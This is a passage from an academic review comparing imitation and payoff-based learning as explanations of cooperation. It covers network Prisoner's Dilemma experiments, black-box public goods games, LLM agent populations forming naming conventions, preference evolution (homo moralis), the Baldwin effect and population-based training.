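Even the corrected figures may be too high. If a defector and a cooperator have equally many cooperating neighbours, the defector earns €0.40 more, so the most successful neighbour is usually a defector, and anyone who defects appears to be copying. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* (2012) makes this point about an apparent imitation rate of around 75 per cent. If the most successful neighbour defected 95 per cent of the time, a student who ignored all neighbours and defected three times in four would still match that neighbour's choice about 73 per cent of the time. The rise over the rounds could likewise mean that students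 were learning from their own payoffs to defect.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) found the same ambiguity on a larger grid. Over 70 per cent of actions were consistent with copying the best neighbour. But when simulated players always copied their best neighbour, cooperation either disappeared or became almost universal, depending on how they started, and never settled at the level the experimenters observed.

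Cases in which a student and all four neighbours had chosen the same action are more informative, because copying could only lead the student to repeat it. Yet defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, though the second figure is based on only 45 cases. Theorists usually assume much lower rates of spontaneous change, and high rates break up the clusters that protect cooperators in models of copying. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent and then declined in much the same way whether or not the neighbours were fixed.

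### People on networks

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation When Humans Play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how network structure affects cooperation in an experiment with 1,229 people. They placed 625 people on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 on a network where some people had many more neighbours than others. Models of copying had predicted that uneven networks would help cooperation, but the two groups cooperated at similar levels. Cooperation was also similar in control sessions where neighbours changed every round.

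In these experiments, people who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had defected usually kept defecting, whatever their neighbours did. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, call this moody conditional cooperation and list at least five experiments that show it. People can behave this way without looking at their neighbours' payoffs.

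Cimini and Sánchez then used simulations to investigate which revision protocol could produce and sustain this behaviour. Each agent had three numbers: its probability of cooperating after defecting, its basic probability of cooperating after cooperating, and how strongly it responded to its neighbours after cooperating. Agents revised these numbers using one of several protocols, including proportional imitation, copying the best neighbour, copying at random, best response and reinforcement learning with an aspiration level.

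Under the copying rules, usually only one set of numbers survived each run, and it differed from run to run. The final level of cooperation generally depended on the network and was often zero. Only reinforcement learning led to stable moody conditional cooperation and to similar levels of cooperation on every network, as in the experiments.

This is some of the best evidence for reinforcement, because the simulation matched several findings at once and the alternatives did not. But the agents could only choose among moody conditional strategies, so the simulation explains why certain values of the three numbers persist, but not why people respond to neighbours in this way.

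The evidence also supports one kind of reinforcement learning and not others. The network hardly affects cooperation among Cimini and Sánchez's agents, which compare payoffs with an aspiration level, but the number of neighbours strongly affects cooperation among Ku and colleagues' agents, which learn Q-values. Calling both "reinforcement learning" obscures the difference in their predictions about networks.

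### Learning from one's own payoffs

Withholding information about other people is a more direct way to test whether players need to copy them. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-Based Learning Explains the Decline in Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, analysed experiments that did this with groups of four. In one condition, the experimenters told players only that they could put coins into a "black box", which would return some number of coins. The players didn't know they were in a game with other people. In a standard condition, they knew the rules and saw what others contributed. In a third, they also saw what others earned.

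In many public goods experiments, people start by contributing about half of their money and then contribute less each round. A common explanation is that they are willing to cooperate but stop when others contribute too little. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that a rule by which people adjust their contributions to raise their own income fitted the data better. When people could also see how others' contributions related to their earnings, they no longer tended to match others' contributions.

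In *Learning in a Black Box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to change their contribution after their payoff fell than after it rose. People also tended to keep moving their contribution in the same direction if they then earned more, and to reverse direction if they earned less.

The same two patterns appeared among people who had full information, and both groups approached the Nash equilibrium at about the same speed. People in the black-box condition had nobody to copy, so copying can't be necessary for the decline in contributions. People with full information may still have done some copying, but that isn't needed to explain how fast they changed.

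The people in the black box compared each payoff with the previous one and searched for a better contribution in the direction of the last improvement. This is close to reinforcement learning, and more like roughly estimating a payoff gradient. It differs from the Cross rule, under which any positive payoff makes the last action more likely.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a different test because play should cycle under many learning rules. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had groups of eight people play several versions of it. At each moment, every player's payoff depended on the whole group's actions. A coloured map on the screen showed what each possible mixture of the three actions would currently earn.

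When players could change their mixtures only gradually, the group's play cycled clearly, and the direction, size and speed of the cycles agreed with standard learning models. When players could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds of simultaneous choices, cycles were weak or absent, as in earlier experiments. Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium.

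The experiment shows that the cycles in the theory can occur among people. It doesn't show which protocol caused them, because both copying and learning can lead a group from Rock to Paper to Scissors. The coloured map also showed players the payoffs of actions they weren't using, as in the models of best response and exponential learning. Players who saw only their own payoffs would have had to try Paper to find out that it was doing well, and by then the group might have moved on.

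### Conventions among language models

Language-model agents make some of these tests easier, because researchers control exactly what the agents remember. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how groups of these agents agree on a name. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a name from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters, including the names both agents picked and the points, and nobody told it about the rest of the group.

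Populations of 24 to 200 agents agreed on one name without central coordination. Some names won more often than others even when single agents with no history showed no preference among them, so the bias arose from the interactions. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn an established convention.

The models' weights didn't change during the game, so all the adaptation came from each agent's record of its recent encounters. This resembles reinforcement because the record includes past payoffs, but it also includes the partners' choices. An agent that remembers three partners who said M and two who said Q might choose M because M has earned it more points, because M is the common choice, or because it expects the next partner to say M. All three rules would establish a convention. Removing the partners' choices from the record and leaving only the agent's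 own choices and points would test whether payoffs are enough.

Even a clear result from language models wouldn't settle how people form conventions, because the models learned from human text, which contains many descriptions of coordination. They may recognise the game and reason about it from the first round.

### How well reinforcement explains human cooperation

Zheng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a potential unifying framework for cooperation, trust, fairness and resource sharing, and regard copying and reinforcement as complementary. Much of their case consists of simulations that reproduce some human behaviour, and they acknowledge that few behavioural experiments have directly tested the principles of reinforcement learning.

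Experiments and simulations use reinforcement to explain opposite outcomes. In Burton-Chellew and colleagues' analysis, cooperation declines because people learn from their payoffs that contributing lowers their earnings. In the simulations of Q-learners, reinforcement sustains cooperation. Both could be right, since the simulated agents remember the past and look ahead, while a player with a black box mainly searches for a better payoff. If so, the laboratory evidence that people learn from payoffs is not evidence that learning sustains their cooperation.

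The timescales are also very different. Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds and measured cooperation over the last ten thousand. A person playing one round every ten seconds would need about 230 days without a break to play two million rounds. The students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment played 25 rounds, and about 70 per cent of them cooperated in the first, before anyone had received a payoff. An account of human cooperation therefore has to include whatever people bring from outside the laboratory.

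Zheng and colleagues' review identifies the choice of what agents observe as another open problem. Modellers can make this choice quite freely, and it affects the results. Agents with four neighbours could distinguish three situations in the public goods model and five in Ku and colleagues' model. The review gives another example, in which agents do well by choosing the less crowded of two options. In early models, Q-learners remembered only their own last choice, and crowding continued to fluctuate widely. In later models, they knew how many agents had made each choice and could coordinate well if they explored a moderate amount and valued both experience and the future. A model's resemblance to people is weak evidence if the modeller can try several versions and keep the one that resembles them.

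Other models fit the same facts, a point also conceded in the review. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline of cooperation in their experiment using a model whose agents either copied the best neighbour or chose at random, with random choices becoming rarer over time. These agents did not learn from their own payoffs. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) examines whether simulated Q-learners help to predict human choices in repeated two-person games, but it also cites work that explains cooperation by risk dominance, without a learning rule.

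Evidence that people care about the future doesn't favour reinforcement either. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew how many rounds remained than when the game could continue indefinitely. A Q-learner that values future rewards could behave this way, but so could someone who reasons that a partner has no motive to be trustworthy in the last round.

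Better tests would use the fact that protocols need different information. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proposes experiments that vary what people can see, or that record what they ask to see. The black-box experiments have shown that people can learn without information about others. An experiment could now show people both their own payoffs and their neighbours', in a game where the action that has worked best for them differs from the one their most successful neighbour is using.

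## Selection on preferences and on learning rules

People who cooperate in the first round of an experiment presumably do so partly because of what they learned earlier in life. But how a person learns depends on what they find rewarding and how strongly they respond to it, and people may partly inherit both. If so, individuals learn within their lives while selection slowly changes what people want or how they learn.

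### Preferences as the inherited trait

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit preferences instead of actions. Preferences guide behaviour, behaviour yields material payoffs, and those payoffs (here, numbers of offspring) determine which preferences spread. Utility affects selection only through behaviour. An altruist who puts a weight of 0.7 on the other player's payoff values mutual cooperation at 5.1, but has 3 offspring from it, as any other player would.

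Suppose a population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and contains both these altruists, who learn to cooperate, and selfish agents, who learn to defect. Agents cannot see each other's preferences. If partners meet at random, selfish agents always have more offspring, as defectors did when individuals inherited their actions. Altruism therefore dies out, even though the remaining altruists still prefer to cooperate.

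Partners often don't meet at random, however. Relatives interact more with each other than with strangers, and so do neighbours and people who share a religion. Suppose that in a share r of meetings an agent meets its own kind for certain, and that the other meetings are random. If x is the share of altruists, the average payoffs are

altruist: 3r + (1 − r) × 3x

selfish agent: r + (1 − r)(1 + 4x)

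and the altruist's advantage is

3r − 1 − (1 − r)x

When altruists are very rare (x near 0), they have more offspring than defectors if r is above 1/3. When nearly everyone is an altruist (x near 1), they have more offspring only if r is above 1/2. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mixture. At r = 0.4, for example, one-third of the population is altruistic, and both kinds have 1.8 offspring on average. Altruists need a higher r to stay common than to spread when rare because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

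### How much morality does selection favour?

Those thresholds assume only two types. With r = 0.6, altruists who always cooperate can keep out agents who always defect, but not agents who defect occasionally. A rare type that cooperates five times in six has about 3.02 offspring, while the residents have 3.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection choose among almost any preferences. They keep the assumption that preferences are hidden, and find that one kind stands out as stable. An agent of this kind maximises

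(1 − κ) × its own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does

They call this agent *homo moralis* because the second part of its utility function resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Its degree of morality is κ, and at κ = 0 it is selfish. The stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, r.

A rare mutant meets its own kind with probability r and a resident otherwise. Its expected number of offspring is therefore (1 − r) times its payoff against the residents, plus r times its payoff against a copy of itself. *Homo moralis* with κ = r maximises this same quantity, so residents of this type already play what would be best for a mutant, and a mutant can at most equal them.

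In the 2012 working version, Alger and Weibull give a formula for how such agents play two-action games. With the payoffs used here, they cooperate with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r) when r is between 1/4 and 2/3, never below that range and always above it. The share of cooperative play at the stable outcome is then:

| Share of meetings with one's own kind | Only altruists who cooperate and selfish agents who defect | Any preferences possible |
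|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

If each child is equally likely to take its preferences from either parent, full siblings have r = 1/2, because half the time both take them from the same parent. In games between siblings, selection would therefore favour cooperating two-thirds of the time.

Ordinary altruists with a weight of 0.5 also settle at two-thirds cooperation when they play each other, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether an agent is moral or altruistic. To learn, an altruist needs to see what its partner received, while a moral agent needs to know the game, because it has to work out the payoff from both players acting alike, even if that has never happened.

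Alger and Weibull's result suggests that morality would beat altruism where the two lead to different behaviour, but Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that it would not. They object that the definition of stability requires residents to do better than mutants in every equilibrium, so residents pass without any comparison of payoffs if there is no equilibrium. (The 2012 working version of Alger and Weibull's paper acknowledges this and calls it stability by "walk over".) Akdeniz and colleagues construct a public goods game where this happens, then try to restore an equilibrium by letting players randomise in one of two ways. Under the first, moral agents and altruists behave differently, but altruists earn more and can invade. Under the second, moral agents resist invasion, but everything they do in equilibrium is also an equilibrium among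 altruists. Allowing the two players to take different roles gives the same pair of results.

This is a convincing objection to the claim that selection favours morality over altruism. It does not affect the result about behaviour, which is what matters for a population of learners. When preferences are hidden, the amount of assortment determines how far selection moves behaviour away from selfishness. Without assortment, selfish preferences are stable under Alger and Weibull's conditions.

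### When agents can see each other's preferences

Visible preferences can change how a partner behaves. In Hawk-Dove, an agent that enjoys fighting will play Hawk whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner who knows this plays Dove. While such agents are rare, they get a payoff of 2 from almost every meeting. If their taste for fighting were hidden, it would not make partners back down. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, examines a related preference, the wish to harm someone who has harmed you. Although retaliation can't undo the damage, individuals with an incentive to retaliate can have greater reproductive success.

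Visible preferences don't help altruists in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because selfish partners defect against them anyway. They do help a type that prefers to cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else. If x is the share of this type, its members earn an average of 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x while selfish agents earn 1, so the type spreads from any positive starting share.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) prove general results for random matching. When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out universal defection here. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable, including universal defection.

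Discriminating cooperators can invade even when preferences are rarely visible. Suppose that in one meeting in a hundred, both partners learn each other's preferences for certain. Discriminating cooperators gain 2 whenever this happens with another discriminating cooperator, and they lose nothing in other meetings, where they defect. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the quality of the signal matters more than its frequency. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria stay stable however often agents receive it.

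Losses from mistakes help to explain why. Suppose that discriminating cooperators make up one in a thousand of the population and mistake a selfish partner for one of their own in a tenth of meetings. If each mistake lowers their payoff by 1, mistakes lower it by about 0.1 per meeting on average, while recognising their own kind raises it by at most 0.002.

### Learning rules as the inherited trait

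Selection can also act on how individuals learn. In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must bring a population to the evolutionarily stable strategy of the game it plays. If a rule left the population anywhere else, some action would have a higher payoff than the learners' current ones, and a mutant with a better rule would find it. Harley proposed a rule that chooses each action in proportion to its remembered payoffs, much like Roth and Erev's. Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida criticised the argument in 1987.

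A population can reach the stable mixture without any of its members learning it. Suppose that everyone is a Q-learner with an exploration temperature of 0.5, so that play in Hawk-Dove settles at about 40 per cent Hawk. Doves then earn 0.6, while the learners average 0.52. A mutant that always plays Dove and never learns does better than the learners, so its type spreads. As it does, the share of Hawk falls towards one-third, where both actions pay 2/3. When the payoffs are equal, the learners play each action half the time, so the population settles at one-third mutants and two-thirds learners.

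Harley's conclusion holds for this population as a whole, which is at one-third Hawk, but not for the learning rule, which leads each learner to a policy other than the stable one. If learning also slightly lowers a learner's payoff, learners can't survive in this game, because a mixture of born Hawks and born Doves earns 2/3 without that loss.

So in a game that never changes, selection tends to replace learning with fixed behaviour, and a model needs some source of change for learning to persist. In Slimane Dridi and Laurent Lehmann's models from the 2010s, individuals inherit learning rules and play games whose payoffs fluctuate during their lives, so no fixed action is always best.

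Other agents can also be a source of change, as in the Stag Hunt simulations with opponent-aware (LOLA) learners. Bouteiller and colleagues gave each agent a permanent learning rule, so their results don't show whether LOLA would survive selection. Early on, when few agents hunt stag, hunting it has a low payoff, and ordinary learners earn more than LOLA learners because they avoid it. If the population then shifts towards Stag, ordinary learners have to reverse what they learned, while LOLA learners are already hunting stag. Which rule earns more over a lifetime depends on how long each phase lasts, and once everyone hunts stag the two earn the same.

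### The Baldwin effect

Learning can affect how selection acts on genes even if children inherit nothing their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, but the idea remained marginal in biology until Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a very small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each of their 1,000 organisms had 20 genes, and each gene set one connection in a simple neural network. A gene could be correct, incorrect or plastic. If it was plastic, the organism could set the connection by trial and error. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter incorrect and half plastic. The network was useless unless all 20 connections were correct.

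An organism with an incorrect gene could never succeed. One without any could guess the settings of its plastic genes at random, up to 1,000 times, and stopped when it found the right combination. Its fitness was

1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

where g is the number of guesses it needed. An organism that never succeeded had a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 genes correct had a fitness of 20.

Without learning, selection has nothing to work with until a complete set of genes turns up by luck. Learning gives value to an incomplete set, as Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, puts the mechanism. With n plastic genes, a guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every plastic gene that a correct one replaces halves the expected search. For organisms without incorrect genes, the formula gives these average values:

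| Plastic genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

About three of the original 1,000 organisms have no incorrect gene, and the best of these leave many more offspring than the rest. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, but without learning it would have stayed at about 1.

The table also shows why organisms may go on learning. Going from ten plastic genes to five raises fitness by 11.5, but going from five to none raises it by only 0.6. When learning is easy, organisms that learn do almost as well as those that don't need to, so selection only weakly favors the latter.

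*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) distinguishes two changes in the Baldwin effect: selection favours the ability to learn a useful behaviour, and later the behaviour becomes innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that Hinton and Nowlan's run showed only the first change, since many plastic genes remained at the end. In a repeat with the same settings, one gene had become plastic in every organism by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so the complete behaviour could no longer become innate.

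Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the simulation many times, ending each run when all the organisms were genetically identical or the innate solution had become impossible. With learning, the fully correct set of genes took over in about 17 per cent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that without learning the probability of this happening is about 9 in 100 million, extrapolating from runs that started with more correct genes.

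That benefit depends on the starting conditions and on the number of guesses. If plastic genes are rare at first and nearly half of all genes are already correct, learning makes the innate solution less likely. For 20 genes, the innate solution is most likely to take over when organisms have around 250 guesses, far fewer than the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed.

Fontanari and Santos then made the learning rule heritable by adding a gene for the maximum number of guesses. Selection favoured large numbers rather than the value most favourable to the innate solution, because an organism with more guesses available has higher fitness even if it needs the same number to succeed. Selection on individual learners therefore need not improve the learning rule for the population's long-run evolution.

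The target in Hinton and Nowlan's model is fixed, which limits what their result implies for games. In a game, a behaviour that is best against the current population may no longer be best by the time it has become innate.

### When offspring inherit what their parents learned

Children pick up habits from their parents, though not through their genes, and anyone can copy a trained computer program with all it has learned. In such cases, learning and selection both change the policy. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2021) models asexual agents whose offspring inherit the updated strategy. It finds that learning can speed up adaptation even if agents never communicate, because they can estimate from their own experience which change would raise their fitness.

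To see how the two processes combine, we can add the rates already worked out for varied populations of Cross learners and of animals with inherited policies. Let x be the average probability of cooperating and V its variance across agents. If learning runs at speed ℓ and selection at speed s, then

dx/dt = ℓ × g_u × [x(1 − x) − V] + s × g_m × V

where g_u is how much more utility cooperating gives than defecting, and g_m is the same difference in offspring. If the two differences are equal and so are the two speeds, this is the replicator equation again.

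When the action that gives more utility leaves fewer offspring, learning and selection push behaviour in opposite directions, and the spread of policies across agents determines which has the larger effect. Suppose that everyone has an altruistic weight of 0.7, that half of play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is cooperative, and that selection is a hundred times slower than learning. Cooperating then gives 0.95 more utility but 1.5 fewer offspring. If half the agents cooperate 99 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent, cooperation rises. If the two halves instead cooperate 99.9 and 0.1 per cent of the time, cooperation falls, because agents this committed to one action have almost stopped learning and even slow selection has a larger effect.

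*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to recover after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, policies are fixed from birth and the population adapts only through selection. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best for further learning.

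In each generation of their model, one of two actions succeeds for everybody and the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, an individual maximises its expected offspring by always choosing it. A lineage that did so would die out the first time the other action succeeded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run chooses the first action 70 per cent of the time. This behaviour is called probability matching, and a person paid to guess which light will come on earns less by doing it. Selection could therefore favour a learning rule that looks like a mistake in a single individual when all its relatives face the same outcome.

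Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a lineage is by the growth it loses compared with the best policy. Under selection alone, recovery can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the right policy. Inherited learning removes this dependence on the starting number, and searching among variants is faster still, if learning works well enough. The gain in speed grows roughly as twice the logarithm of the number of variants in the most favourable case, but approaches a ceiling for harder problems.

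Faster search has a drawback when agents judge their variants by the wrong standard. Suppose their test rewards choosing the first action 90 per cent of the time when 70 per cent is best. Testing more variants then gets them to 90 per cent sooner, and they stay there, growing about 14 per cent less per generation than they could. Selection acts on actual offspring, so it would eventually favour a lineage with the right standard, but a lineage that started as a millionth of the population would need about 90 generations to catch up.

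Engineers combine the two processes in population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Many neural networks learn in parallel. Periodically, a poorly performing network copies the weights and settings, such as the learning rate, of a better one, and then alters the settings slightly. The weights carry what the better network has learned, and the settings amount to an inherited learning rule.

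In 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues used this method to train agents for a capture-the-flag video game and let selection change the rewards too. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, while selection depended on winning matches. This is close to the indirect evolutionary approach, with internal rewards as preferences and wins as material payoffs. One difference is that a copy starts from a trained policy instead of learning from the beginning.

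### When the two timescales can be separated

The indirect evolutionary approach normally assumes that agents finish learning before selection changes the mix of preferences. A modeller can then calculate the equilibrium payoffs for each mix and use only those for selection. The assumption is usually reasonable for genetically inherited preferences and simple games, because a human generation lasts decades and people can learn such games in minutes. It is less safe for values that spread by upbringing or fashion, since these may change about as fast as habits.

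Even a long generation can be too short for agents to reach equilibrium if their preferences make learning slow. For example, consider exponential learners with an altruistic weight of 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.01, who start by cooperating half the time. Among defectors, cooperating gives them 1.8 more utility than defecting, so they reach 99 per cent cooperation in about 260 rounds. Among cooperators, the difference is only 0.1, so they need about 4,600. If they live for 1,000 rounds among cooperators, they are still defecting about a quarter of the time when they die, and so leave more offspring than the equilibrium calculation predicts.

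Separation also needs learning to have a predictable end point. In the Stag Hunt, the same preferences can lead to all Stag or all Hare, so the payoffs that selection acts on depend on where each generation starts. When play cycles instead, a modeller can use average payoffs only if a lifetime covers many cycles.

Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, study the case where the timescales overlap. Their agents represent simple microrobots that copy policies from one another. Each keeps a running memory of how its policy has performed, and when two meet, the one with the higher remembered reward is more likely to pass its policy on. If meetings are rare relative to the time needed to form a memory, the memory is a fair record of the current policy. When meetings are frequent, an agent's remembered reward may reflect a policy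 it no longer uses.

To reduce this problem, the agent that copies a policy also copies the memory that goes with it. Nothing of its previous policy or experience remains, so for the population the event is equivalent to one agent dying and another reproducing, even though the robot persists. The theory of Jung and colleagues doesn't require the timescales to be completely separate. It replaces the true reward with an effective reward that includes the effects of movement and memory and determines how the distribution of policies changes. The theory agreed well with their simulations, including some in which the timescales overlapped.

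Population-based training involves the same choice about timing. A lower learning rate can improve a network's results at once by making its updates less noisy, but it can also slow later progress. Comparing the networks too soon favours the setting with the quick gain. Waiting longer gives a better test of each learning rule, but leaves time for fewer rounds of selection.
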